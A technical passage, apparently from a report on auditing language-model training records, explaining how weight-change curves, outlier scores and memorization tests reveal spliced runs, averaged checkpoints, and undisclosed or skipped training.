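| 3 | 2,000–3,000 | 0.00060 | 1.00 |
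| 10 | 9,000–10,000 | 0.00036 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 13,000–14,000 | 0.00016 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 17,000–18,000 | 0.00006 | 0.10 |

The first segments will probably be higher than this, because updates agree more at the start of training. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the agreement between successive movements in the matrices fell quickly at first and then dropped below one half. The curve for an honest run therefore usually rises during warm-up, peaks near the end of warm-up and then declines with the learning rate. If the developer holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, the curve should be nearly flat until the final decay.

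A long run with many checkpoints gives a smoother curve. Pythia's warm-up lasted 1,430 of 143,000 steps, so it affects only the first two 1,000-step segments. After that, the average learning rate changes by at most about 3% from one segment to the next.

Weight decay also affects the curve. The three smallest models in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, so at the peak, weight decay shrank the matrices by one part in 10,000 per step. Without gradient updates, 1,000 such steps would reduce their norm by almost 10%. In practice, gradient updates increase the norm until the two effects balance and it levels off. The individual weights keep changing, so a constant norm does not mean that training has stopped. Pythia's developers exempted biases and normalization weights from weight decay, which is another reason to expect different curves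 for different tensors.

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which may also contribute to the partial reversals in Pythia. Wang and colleagues suggest investigating whether the weights behave like a particle pushed around by random forces and pulled back by a spring, but they have not tested this.

In a genuine run, the curve for one type of tensor can also bend slowly where the schedule does not, and even the training loss can rise. In the 70-million-weight model, directional agreement in the query, key and value matrices (the inputs to attention) started rising near step 50,000, about when the smoothed training loss reached its minimum. It peaked near step 75,000, after the loss had begun to rise, and then fell again. The other matrices changed less. Wang and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove a causal link.

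### When rounding hides small changes

The checkpoint's number format limits how small a change the verifier can measure. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 2-byte format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The next number it can represent after 1, for example, is about 1.0078. Rounding a weight to the nearest available value changes it by up to about 0.4%.

Over a whole tensor, these rounding errors come to about 0.15% of its norm. If the weights moved by 0.1% of their norm between two late checkpoints, most would round to the same stored value as before and a few would jump to the next one, so the measured change would be about 0.2%. Rounding can therefore make a small change look twice as large and hide differences between segments where the weights change little. It matters most near the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest.

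The best remedy is the 4-byte copy of the weights that developers often keep with the optimizer's state. If they did not save one, the verifier can count how many stored weights are identical in both checkpoints. A large share means rounding dominates the measurement. The published Pythia checkpoints use float16, another 2-byte format, which rounds most weights by at most about 0.05%, so they suit this kind of measurement better than bfloat16 files.

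### Honest causes of jumps

An honest developer can usually explain a jump in the weights, but the verifier should look for evidence for the explanation beyond the developer's word. A document that the developer committed to during training is a good start. A measurement on the checkpoints is better, because it doesn't depend on the document being truthful.

Loss spikes are the most familiar cause of a large jump in the weights. A bad batch or numerical trouble produces abnormally large gradients, and the loss rises sharply before recovering. But Adam limits how far a single bad batch can move the weights, because the large gradient enters v as well as m. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, one bad batch moves a weight by at most about 0.45 learning rates in one step, and by about 6 in total as its contribution to m decays. A thousand steps of pure noise move a weight by about 32 learning rates.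 Because unrelated movements add in squares, one bad batch increases the distance moved over those thousand steps by less than 2%, or by at most about 40% with β₂ = 0.999. A large jump therefore needs a longer disturbance or a high β₂. The spike should appear in the loss and gradient-norm logs, and the verifier can load the nearest checkpoint and check whether the named batch produces an unusually large gradient.

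Restarts can cause jumps if the developer lost the optimizer's state. With m and v reset to zero, Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, which is about four times the usual distance when gradients are pure noise. The effect on a 1,000-step segment is small unless these steps destabilize the model. If the developer also repeated the warm-up, the weight change may fall instead. The restart log should record the event, and the step counter in the next saved optimizer state should have restarted from zero. The verifier can test for a lost state directly by re-running the segment with an empty optimizer state and checking whether it reaches the reported checkpoint.

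Overlapping logs can help confirm that the developer restored the state properly when resuming a run. For the 410-million-weight Pythia model, Wang and colleagues joined two public training logs at step 35,000 and found that the losses differed by at most 0.019 where the logs overlapped. The log of the 1-billion-weight model has three parts with overlaps of 49 steps, in which the losses agree to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Agreement this close suggests that the resumed run repeated the same computation, unless someone copied the entries.

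A change in learning rate is the easiest cause to check. The weight change should rise or fall in rough proportion to the learning rate, so dividing the weight change by the declared learning rate should remove the jump. Training software usually saves the current learning rate with the optimizer's state, so the verifier can also compare that value with the declared schedule.

Larger batches average out more of the noise in the gradient. Adam then rescales the cleaner gradient, so the part of the update that is consistent across batches becomes larger. Open-1B's batches roughly tripled in size during training, which could have increased that part by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. The settings file should show the new batch size. The verifier can also compute gradients on several batches of each size from the same checkpoint. If noise dominates, the gradient norm for the larger batches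 should be about 1/√3, or 58%, of the norm for the smaller ones. If the developer saves checkpoints after a fixed number of tokens instead of steps, larger batches also mean fewer steps per segment, which reduces the weight change.

Changing the data mixture changes the direction in which the weights move. If the developer raises the share of program code, for example, the weight change may suddenly get larger and its cosine with the previous change may fall. The committed data order should show the switch at that step. The verifier can also measure the loss on held-out text from each source, and should see a distinct improvement on code just after the switch.

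Developers often lengthen the context, the amount of text the model can process at once, towards the end of training. The model then has to relate tokens that are further apart than in its earlier training, so the attention matrices are likely to change more than the other weights. The settings file should give the new length and any change in how the model encodes positions. The verifier can confirm the extension by measuring the loss on tokens beyond the old limit in long documents. This loss should be high before the change and much lower after it.

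Averaged checkpoints are harder to spot from the size of the change alone. Some developers average several recent checkpoints because the result often performs better than the last one. If a developer averages the last five checkpoints, and the segments between them have equal lengths and uncorrelated directions, the average lies about 1.1 segment lengths from the final checkpoint, which looks normal. But the move from the final checkpoint to the average points backwards, with a cosine of about −0.73 to the last real segment. The developer should name the checkpoints it averaged so that the verifier can recompute the average and check that it matches the file except for rounding.

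Developers often make several of these changes at the same step. For example, a final stage may start with new data, a longer context and a different learning rate. The verifier then has to check each change, because one that did happen may explain only part of the jump.

### Deciding which segments stand out

Choi and colleagues leave open how far a segment's weight change must differ from its neighbours' before the verifier re-runs it. They say only that the threshold should depend on how much re-running the verifier can afford. A workable rule has four steps:

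1. Divide each weight change by the average learning rate of its segment.
2. Take several neighbours on each side of the suspect segment, leave out the suspect itself, and find their median.
3. Find the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the neighbours from that median. Multiply it by 1.4826, so that it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data.
4. Subtract the neighbours' median from the suspect's value and divide by the scaled MAD.

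Suppose the corrected weight changes of five neighbours are 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.8, and the suspect's is 6.1. The median is 5.0. The distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the MAD is 0.1 and the scaled MAD is 0.148. The score is (6.1 − 5.0) / 0.148, or about 7.4.

An ordinary standard deviation would work badly here if the verifier included the suspect when computing it, because an outlier inflates the spread used to judge it. The six values have a mean of 5.15 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so the suspect is only 2.0 standard deviations from the mean. In a group of six, no value can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

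The learning-rate correction matters most for runs with few checkpoints. Between segments 8 and 12 of the GPT-2 run, the average learning rate fell from about 0.00046 to 0.00025. Without the correction, this planned decline would look like random variation among neighbouring segments, and a real jump would get a much lower score. The correction is less reliable during warm-up, when the update directions are also changing quickly. The verifier should compare those early segments with the same stage of a similar run, or re-run one of the segments.

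A score of 5 is a reasonable starting threshold. If that flags more segments than the verifier can re-run, the verifier can start with the highest scores. It should also flag strongly negative scores, since a segment with less training than declared may change the weights less than its neighbours do. The scaled MAD also needs a minimum, perhaps 1% of the median. Without one, if four neighbours measured 5.0 and one measured 5.1, the MAD would be zero and even a trivial difference from the median would get an infinite score.

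Scoring every tensor separately requires a stricter threshold than scoring the whole model. A run with 143 segments and 100 tensors produces 14,300 scores. If these followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.5 would flag about seven of them by chance, while a threshold of 5 would almost never flag any. Real scores are extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts, especially when the verifier uses only five neighbours, because the MAD of so few numbers is uncertain. Ten neighbours are safer if the run has enough checkpoints.

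The rule finds isolated jumps. If a disturbance covers more than half of the neighbours, it shifts the median and the disturbed segments look normal. A new training stage can also move the whole curve to a different level. When that happens, the verifier should score each segment against neighbours from its own stage.

A score can also jump because its baseline moved. Wang and colleagues saw this in the 70-million-weight Pythia model, using a more elaborate statistic calibrated against randomly regrouped weights. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the calibrated score fell from 0.354 to zero because the random baseline shifted, while the quantity it was based on fell only from 0.9959 to 0.9952. A verifier should therefore look at the corrected weight changes before using computation to investigate a high score.

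The score measures how unusual a segment is, and the scaling formulas estimate roughly how much extra training would explain a high score. In the example, the weights moved 22% further in the suspect segment than in its neighbours. Producing that difference through extra steps would take about 49% more steps if updates are uncorrelated (1.22² ≈ 1.49), but only 22% more if they all point the same way.

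## Finding a splice between two runs

A splice between runs that started from different random weights usually produces a weight change many times larger than any other in the record. If the two runs are branches of one run, the change may be less than twice the normal size, so the verifier needs other evidence.

### Why separate runs end far apart

Two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, because the products of their corresponding entries are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel when summed. The weights of two models that start from different random seeds stay nearly at right angles through training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.0004 between the final weights of two such models, each with one billion weights.

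One reason is that the units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the function, a property that *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls permutation symmetry. A simple hidden layer computes M₁·σ(M₂·x), where x is the input, M₂ and M₁ hold the incoming and outgoing weights, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. If F is a matrix that reorders the units, then

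M₁Fᵀ · σ(F·M₂·x) = M₁ · σ(M₂·x)

because Fᵀ restores the original order. For example, take two units with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and 3. The function is the same, but the weight vectors (1, 2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 3) are 3.2 apart, which is large for vectors of norm 3.9.

Choi and colleagues point out that reordering the units in the starting weights only changes their order in the final model. Every order is therefore equally likely, and two random starts will practically never lead to the same one.

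The distance between two weight vectors A and B follows from their norms and their cosine:

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2·‖A‖·‖B‖·cos(A, B)

If the two models' weights each have norm 100 and are at right angles, they are √20,000 ≈ 141 apart. A genuine segment late in training might move the same model by 5, so the jump at the splice would be 28 times the normal weight change. A weak resemblance between the runs barely reduces the distance. Another run in the jailbreak study ended at a cosine of 0.110 with one of the other models, which in this example would reduce the distance only to 133. By contrast, neighbouring checkpoints 5 apart have a cosine of 0.999. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) likewise found that checkpoints along a single run stay similar in their weights and predictions.

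The verifier should compare weight matrices separately from tensors that start at a fixed value, such as the normalization weights in the Solar Open dispute.

The verifier should also compare the weights in the order in which the developer stored them, since training does not swap units. However, a file conversion can rearrange rows for innocent reasons. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's, which take seconds to minutes on large image classifiers. If reordering reduces the jump to the size of a normal weight change, the checkpoints probably come from the same run and are stored in different layouts.

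A statistical test can also show whether the checkpoints on either side of a jump come from unrelated runs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that calculate, from the weights of two models, how likely their similarity would be if they had started from independent random weights. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, including models fine-tuned on many tokens. The basic tests assume that nobody has disguised the weights, but a further test based on the models' internal activations is meant to work even if someone has. The tests cannot rule out a splice between two branches of the same run, because the branches are related.

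### When the two runs are branches of one run

Suppose a developer trains to checkpoint P and then continues in two branches, A and B. The record follows branch A for m segments and then switches to branch B. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the movements of branch A in each segment, and b₁, b₂ and so on those of branch B, the checkpoints at the splice are:

```
last checkpoint from A     P + a₁ + … + a_m
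next checkpoint, from B    P + b₁ + … + b_m + b_(m+1)
```

The difference between the two checkpoints at the splice contains m movements from A and m + 1 from B. If every movement has length s and is at right angles to all the others, their squared lengths add, so the apparent weight change is s·√(2m + 1). One segment after the branches separate (m = 1), this is 1.7s, or 8.7 in the example with honest weight changes of 5. After ten segments, it is 4.6s.

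This calculation is idealized. Both branches probably learn some of the same things, since they train on similar text, and weight decay pulls both towards zero. Movement that is the same in both branches cancels out, except in the last segment, where only B contributes. If the shared part makes up a fraction q of each movement's squared length, the jump becomes

s · √(1 + 2m·(1 − q))

| Segments since the branches parted (m) | Nothing shared (q = 0) | Half shared (q = 0.5) | Nearly all shared (q = 0.9) |
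|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7s | 1.4s | 1.1s |
| 2 | 2.2s | 1.7s | 1.2s |
| 5 | 3.3s | 2.4s | 1.4s |
| 10 | 4.6s | 3.3s | 1.7s |

If the neighbours are as regular as those in the earlier outlier example, a jump of 1.7s scores about 25, above the suggested threshold of 5. A jump of 1.1s scores about 3, so the verifier would miss it.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much branches share. They continued training from the same checkpoint with the batches in a different order and compared single updates after 200 steps. The difference between the two updates was on average about 1.43 times the length of one update. Two updates of equal length at right angles would differ by √2, or about 1.41, times that length, so the branches were taking nearly unrelated steps.

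But nearly unrelated steps can still add up to a lot of shared movement. If any two updates, whether from the same branch or not, have a cosine of just 0.01, then over 1,000 steps the shared part makes up 91% of the squared movement. An average of 1.43 is too imprecise to rule that out. The Pythia measurements suggest less sharing, at least in small models after the early stage, because a strong, lasting drift in one direction would have made successive segments point the same way, but they partly reversed each other. A verifier who needs a better figure can train one segment twice from the same checkpoint with different data orders and measure the cosine between the two movements. For movements of equal length, that cosine is q.

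Comparing the suspect checkpoint with all earlier ones can also expose a branch. In an honestly reported run, the nearest is normally the preceding checkpoint. After a splice between branches, the nearest is the point where the branches split, as long as they share less than half of their squared movement. For example, if m = 1 and the branches share no movement, the first checkpoint from B is 1.7s from the last checkpoint of A but 1.4s from P. This comparison needs no training, and it suggests where the undeclared branch began.

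How far the branches separate also depends on when they split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical networks, slightly changing one copy and removing all other randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the effect shrank quickly when the change was made later. Language models don't always follow this pattern, since longer pre-training sometimes made them less stable during fine-tuning.

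Sensitivity can also vary greatly within a few thousand steps of one run. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with tiny weight changes, the two copies differed by 39% to 40% of their norm 1,000 steps after the sensitive checkpoint, but by less than 1.5% after the less sensitive one. A verifier therefore cannot apply a single mid-run value of s or q everywhere.

Some splices between branches are clerical mistakes. Suppose a run goes wrong at step 9,000, and the developer returns to step 7,000 and continues with different batches. If the record lists the abandoned checkpoints for steps 8,000 and 9,000, followed by step 10,000 from the new branch, it contains a splice. The developer should be able to produce the missing checkpoints from the new branch, with hashes published at the time and a matching entry in the restart log.

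### The splice experiment

Choi and colleagues tested a splice on their GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each batch had 491,520 tokens, so training used about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They ran all their experiments on four A40 graphics processors.

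Choi and colleagues then built a record that followed one GPT-2 run up to the ninth checkpoint and a second run after that. They assumed that the data order came from the dataset-dependent seed on both sides of the splice, so the false record was correct in that respect. The weight-change curve jumped at the switch, and a verifier would have selected that segment for re-execution. They plot the jump but do not give its size, so their experiment can't confirm a particular ratio like the 28 in the example. They also simulated only this splice and did not vary how long the two runs had been apart.

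### The memorization test

A large weight change does not by itself prove a splice, so the verifier can follow it up with the memorization test, which is cheaper than re-execution. For a piece of training text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out text) − (loss of W on d)

A positive value means that the model predicts d better than it predicts typical held-out text. Some text is simply easier than average, however, so the change between consecutive checkpoints is more informative:

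ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

Suppose the loss on held-out text falls from 3.10 to 3.05 during a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's documents falls from 3.20 to 3.08. M rises from −0.10 to −0.03, so ΔM is 0.07. The document's loss is still higher than the held-out loss, but it fell by 0.12 while the held-out loss fell by only 0.05.

To test a whole record, the verifier makes a grid with one row for each data segment and one column for each checkpoint, and enters the average M in each cell. In an honest record, the highest value in each row should be at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, including in a run that passed through the same data twice. The pattern disappeared when they tested a run against a data order it had not used, so it depends on the order of training.

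They also turned this into a statistical test of the declared order. The verifier finds the median ΔM for a random sample from the entire training set, then counts how many items from the declared segment are above it. If the segment had no special connection with the checkpoint, each item would have a 50% chance of being above the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would be above it only about once in 570 attempts. If the effect is weaker and only 55% of the segment's items are above the median, the verifier needs about 540 items for a typical result to be significant at the 1% level. A 1% sample of a GPT-2 segment is more than enough, since it contains about 4,800 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

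The held-out text has to resemble the segment. If a segment is mostly code, the model will also improve on code it has not seen. Comparing that segment with held-out news articles would then give a high ΔM even if the developer had trained on different code. Documents that appear in several segments can also make the pattern harder to see, so the verifier should remove duplicates from its samples.

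### How memorization breaks off at a splice

Memorization fades gradually after its peak, so a checkpoint in an accurate record fits its own segment best but often still fits the preceding segments slightly better than held-out text. In the spliced GPT-2 record, memorization of the earlier segments disappeared abruptly at the splice, because the second run had not followed the declared history before that point. The tenth checkpoint had been trained on its declared segment, so it would have passed a test of that segment alone.

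The verifier must therefore test the suspect checkpoint on several earlier segments. This takes more computation than the basic protocol, which tests each segment only on the checkpoints immediately before and after it. The amount is still small if the weight-change curve has already shown where the splice may be. For the GPT-2 record, testing checkpoints 9 and 10 on 1% of the data from the first nine segments would take about 0.3% of the computation of the original run.

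If the splice joins two branches, the pattern of memorization should also help show when they separated. Suppose the branches separated at checkpoint 7 and the record switches from one to the other at checkpoint 9. Checkpoint 10 should then show memorization of segment 7 and earlier segments, but not of segments 8 and 9. This would support the estimate from the nearest earlier checkpoint. This method works only if the second branch did not train on the declared data for segments 8 and 9. If it trained on that data and other data too, the problem is undisclosed training, and testing for memorization of the declared data cannot reveal it.

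### Checkpoints made up to smooth the curve

A gradual weight-change curve does not prove training either, because a developer can report checkpoints that training did not produce. Choi and colleagues simulated this by training GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then filling the gap between it and a final checkpoint with weighted averages of the two. The loss on held-out text looked normal, but when they ran the memorization test on 1% of the data, the averaged checkpoints did not fit their declared segments the way trained checkpoints do.

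They repeated the experiment with the one-billion-weight Pythia model, replacing the checkpoints between the 67th and 80th with averages. Again, 1% of the data was enough to show that the expected pattern was missing. An average of two models contains some of what each learned, but there is no reason to expect it to fit a particular segment best at a particular point in the record.

A verifier can also check whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line, as weighted averages of two checkpoints do. Successive changes along such a line have a cosine of 1, apart from rounding, whereas successive changes in the Pythia runs partly reversed one another. If the two ends come from unrelated runs, the norm of the weights also falls in the middle. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of norm 100 has a norm of about 71. Neither check needs training data, but only the memorization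 test is supported by an experiment.

### How model size and training stage affect the signal

Choi and colleagues examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights at selected stages of training. Memorization was clearer in the larger models. In the one-billion-weight model, it was still clear in the last few checkpoints, and sampling as little as 0.1% of the data could reveal it. In the 70-million-weight model, it weakened as training went on, and by the last 18 checkpoints the values for recently used text and held-out text overlapped closely. Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker signal near the end of training to the falling learning rate.

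Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured almost the same quantity in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They took 100 sequences from each 1,000-step segment, tracked how the loss on them changed across checkpoints, and subtracted the change on 2,000 held-out sequences. Just after a segment, this difference is the average of ΔM, except that they used the loss on a whole sequence. They were studying memorization rather than checking training records, so their results provide useful independent support.

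Memorization immediately after training rose and fell with the learning rate. How long it lasted depended on model size. The 70-million-weight Pythia model had no lasting memorization. Larger models kept more, and their memorization levelled off after about 25,000 steps. A verifier therefore cannot expect to find a break in memorization of earlier segments in a model that small, but in larger models traces may remain for dozens of segments.

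The end of training weakens some tests more than others. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate writes new text more strongly into the weights but also overwrites older text, while a low rate does less of both. When the rate is low at the end of training, the peak for the latest segment may therefore be small, while memorization of the last few segments survives better. They also found that the pattern in the 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-weight one, so a verifier might use a small model to estimate how many samples a larger one needs.

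*Pythia* (2023), by contrast, reports that a text's position in training made little difference to how often a model could continue it word for word. Lesci and colleagues think the results disagree because the studies used different measures. Exact reproduction is a demanding test, and most text that shifts the loss by a few hundredths never passes it, so the verifier should measure the loss rather than count recited passages.

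### Tests on larger and newer models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the splice or smoothed-checkpoint tests on a larger or newer language model. The direct evidence is one splice in a 124-million-weight model, and smoothed checkpoints in that model and a billion-weight one. Recent work has also taken other approaches. *SciCheck*, for example, screens every submission with a statistical model that needs no checkpoints.

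*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from larger models. They wanted to prove that one model derives from another by showing that it retains traces of the original's training order. For a sample of training texts, they calculated the rank correlation between the probability a model gives each text and the text's position in training. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should have a correlation of about zero.

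In Pythia and OLMo models of around seven billion weights, the correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples made them clear. One OLMo model still had detectable traces of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. Comparing each probability with an independent model's probability for the same text removed much of the variation caused by text difficulty and reduced the necessary sample about tenfold.

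The method has already raised doubts about one public training record. Pythia's developers reported training a 2.8-billion-weight model on the version of the dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ (the probability of such a strong match if there were no connection). This looks like a labelling error, but it shows that a test based on training order can detect a misreported dataset in a real release.

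A verifier could compute the same correlation separately for the declared data before and after a suspected splice. If the final model came from a second run that never used the earlier data in that order, the correlation for the earlier part should be about zero. Nobody seems to have tried this on a spliced record, and a result near zero would be hard to interpret if a model with a truthful record might also have lost the traces of its early training.

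Newer models may also need much larger samples. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models but 5 million for the three generations of OLMo. Their correlation is a different measure from ΔM, so this fiftyfold difference does not apply to it directly. Before treating a missing signal as suspicious, a verifier should therefore run the memorization test on honest segments of the same model to find out how large a sample the test needs.

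## Finding undisclosed and skipped training

In undisclosed training, the developer trains on everything in the record and on other data as well. The main trace is that the weights moved further than the declared steps would have moved them. Unlike a splice of two runs, it leaves no gap in the weights, because each checkpoint follows from the one before it and fits its declared data. When training is skipped, the weights move less than the declared steps would have moved them. The model also never learned from some of the declared text, which the verifier can test directly.

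### How much further extra steps move the weights

By the scaling formulas given earlier, 50% more steps increase the length of the weight change by 22% if the updates are uncorrelated (√1.5 ≈ 1.22) and by 50% if they all point the same way. With 5% more steps, the increase is between 2.5% and 5%.

Whether the verifier notices depends on how much honest neighbours differ from one another. In the earlier outlier example, the neighbours had a median of 5.0 and a scaled MAD of 0.148, a scatter of about 3%. The table shows the results of the same rule, which flags a segment at a score of 5, for that example and for a smoother curve with a scatter of 1%.

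| Extra steps | Extra weight change | Score at 3% scatter | Score at 1% scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22–50% | 7–17 | 22–50 |
| 5% | 2.5–5% | 0.8–1.7 | 2.5–5 |
| 3.1% (one thirty-second) | 1.6–3.1% | 0.5–1.1 | 1.6–3.1 |

On either curve, 50% more training is easy to see, but 5% more is too small to distinguish from ordinary scatter. Even on the smooth curve, 5% more training reaches the threshold only if every update points in the same direction.

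In measurements on real models, the growth was near the lower end of these ranges. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, tracked five sizes of Pythia from step 120,000 to step 130,000. The squared distance grew as the number of steps to a power between 0.83 and 1.1. Uncorrelated updates would give a power of exactly 1. If the same holds within a segment, 50% more steps would add 18% to 25% to the weight change. This is an extrapolation because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The falling learning rate also lowers the exponents a little.

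The effect may be weaker still in long segments. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) examines one layer of OpenCoder, a model trained at a constant learning rate after warm-up. Over 1,000 steps, three of the layer's matrices moved 51% to 67% as far as independent steps would have taken them. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 65% as far early in training but only 30% as far late in training, so later steps were undoing part of the earlier movement. These figures imply that adding 50% more steps to a long, late segment would lengthen the weight change by only 10% to 15%. In the example with 3% scatter, an increase of that size would score between 3 and 5, and the verifier would probably miss it. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, but it is another reason to ask for short segments.

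Extra training on the same kind of text has even less effect on what the model predicts. Kishino and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between checkpoints, which is a measure of how much their predicted probabilities differ. The divergence grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. At that rate, 50% more steps would raise the KL divergence by 6% to 14%, while the squared weight change would rise by 40% to 56%. A verifier looking for this kind of extra training should therefore rely more on the weights than on the loss curve.

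### The added-data experiments

In a test on their 18-segment GPT-2 run, Choi and colleagues added data to the 1st, 10th or 18th segment. They added either 50% more text from the same collection of web pages (about 245 million tokens) or 5% more data from GitHub (about 25 million tokens), and repeated this with four random seeds. The weight-change curve spiked at the altered segment, and re-execution also distinguished altered segments from honest ones. The memorization test on 1% of the data found no difference, even with 50% more text.

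Choi and colleagues then tried a smaller addition on the 70-million-weight Pythia model. Using five seeds, they added 1/32 more text from the same dataset in the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment. They report a visible spike for the 72nd segment, in the middle of training. Re-execution again revealed the additions.

It is surprising that the Pythia spike is visible, because an addition of that size should lengthen the weight change by only 1.6% to 3.1%. Neighbouring segments must have differed by well under 1% for such a small rise to show. That is plausible for a run with 143 segments and a slowly changing learning rate. A verifier with a curve that smooth could set the minimum scatter in the outlier rule below 1% and find smaller additions.

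Choi and colleagues do not explain the other two segments, but each has a likely explanation. The first falls in the warm-up, when the weight change varies too much to provide a baseline for comparison. In the last, the learning rate is at its lowest, so the same percentage rise in weight change looks much smaller on a plot. Dividing the weight change by the learning rate might make the rise visible.

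These experiments altered one segment at a time in two small models, and the results are plotted without the values being stated. They show that additions can lengthen a segment noticeably, but they don't establish how often a verifier would detect an addition. Honest runs also have irregular stretches. Kishino and colleagues left out two of the nine public training runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model because of loss spikes.

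### Why 5% of different data was enough

If the extra GitHub steps had behaved like ordinary ones, they would have lengthened the GPT-2 segment by 2.5% to 5%, which is hard to see. Choi and colleagues observe that data from a different source moves the weights further but do not test why, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

GPT-2 had trained only on web pages, so it probably had a lot to learn about code. Different batches of code would then push the weights in similar directions, and those pushes would add up instead of cancelling. Take 1,000 uncorrelated updates of length 1, which move the weights by √1,000 ≈ 31.6. Now add 50 code updates with an average cosine of 0.1 to each other and none to the rest:

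√(1,000 + 50 + 50 · 49 · 0.1) = √1,295 ≈ 36.0

The weight change is 14% longer, although the segment has only 5% more steps. With an average cosine of 0.3, it is 34% longer.

If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when the declared data already contains plenty of the same kind of text. A verifier can test the explanation on a particular model by computing updates from one checkpoint on several batches of the suspected text and measuring the cosines between the updates.

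### Text the verifier does not have

The memorization test cannot reveal undeclared additions to the training data, because the model still fits the declared data as expected and the verifier has no copy of the undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* makes the same objection to memorization tests in general, arguing that a correct sequence of memorized segments does not rule out further training between them.

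The verifier can test for an undisclosed kind of text without having the exact text used in training. For example, training on some code improves a model's predictions on other code, so the verifier can measure the loss on its own sample of code. If the record declares only web pages but this loss falls much faster in one segment than in the segments before and after it, the developer needs to explain why. The verifier has to guess which kinds of text to test, and the method fails for additions that resemble the declared data, because the model would have improved on that kind of text anyway.

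Single tokens can also be checked in models with separate input and output embedding tables, such as Pythia. In these models, a row of the input table receives a gradient only when its token appears in a batch. If a token appears nowhere in the declared segment, its row should change only through weight decay and what is left of Adam's running averages. Any larger change would mean the token appeared in undeclared text. This check is mainly useful for rare tokens, such as characters from an undeclared language, because a segment of several hundred million tokens contains most of the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues tested neither of these checks in their experiments.

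### Additions spread over the whole run

The outlier rule finds only isolated jumps. If a developer trains for 20% more steps than declared in every segment and the updates are uncorrelated, every weight change is about 10% larger, so no segment stands out.

The verifier cannot make up for this by calculating how long the segments should be. In OpenCoder, the actual movement over 1,000 steps was a third to a half shorter than the simple prediction, so the prediction's error would hide a 10% excess.

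The protocol of Choi and colleagues re-executes random segments of training, which provides the missing baseline by showing how far the declared data alone moves the weights. Suppose re-executing three segments gives weight changes of 4.6, 3.7 and 2.6, but the reported changes are 5.0, 4.1 and 2.8. The reported changes are 8% to 11% larger, which suggests extra training throughout the run. Choi and colleagues propose interpolating between re-executed segments to estimate the weight changes for the others.

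If a share q of the segments contains additions, and the verifier re-executes r segments at random, the chance of picking at least one altered segment is about

1 − (1 − q)^r

If half of the segments contain additions, re-executing four at random gives a 94% chance of selecting at least one of them. If a tenth do, the verifier needs to re-execute 22 for a 90% chance. That means repeating 2.2% of the original training if the run has 1,000 segments, but 22% if it has 100. If only 1% of the segments contain additions, the verifier needs about 230 re-executions for the same chance, which makes random selection impractical for most runs. The verifier then depends on the outlier rule to find those segments, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

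### Estimating how much training the developer skipped

Skipping half of a segment's steps shortens the weight change by 29% to 50%, which scores about −10 to −17 in the example with 3% scatter. Skipping 5% shortens it by only 2.5% to 5%, too little to show on the curve. But when training is skipped, the verifier has the text that was supposed to be used and can check whether the model learned from it.

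The basic memorization test is not enough, because a segment can pass it when the developer trained on only half of the text. Choi and colleagues use a statistic called λ to estimate the largest share of the segment that the developer could have skipped. It builds on ΔM, the rise in memorization over one segment:

1. The verifier computes ΔM for a sample of held-out texts and finds the value that a small share p of them, such as 10%, fall below.
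2. It computes ΔM for a sample of the segment's declared texts and counts the share F that fall below the same value. Texts the model has just trained on rarely do. Let a be their share.
3. If the developer skipped a share κ of the declared texts, those texts behave like held-out ones, so a share p of them fall below the value. The two groups together give F = κ·p + (1 − κ)·a.
4. The second term cannot be negative, so F is at least κ·p. Dividing by p gives λ = F/p ≥ κ.

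This example uses 10,000 declared texts, with p = 10% and a = 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but the four levels of skipping match those in the experiment.

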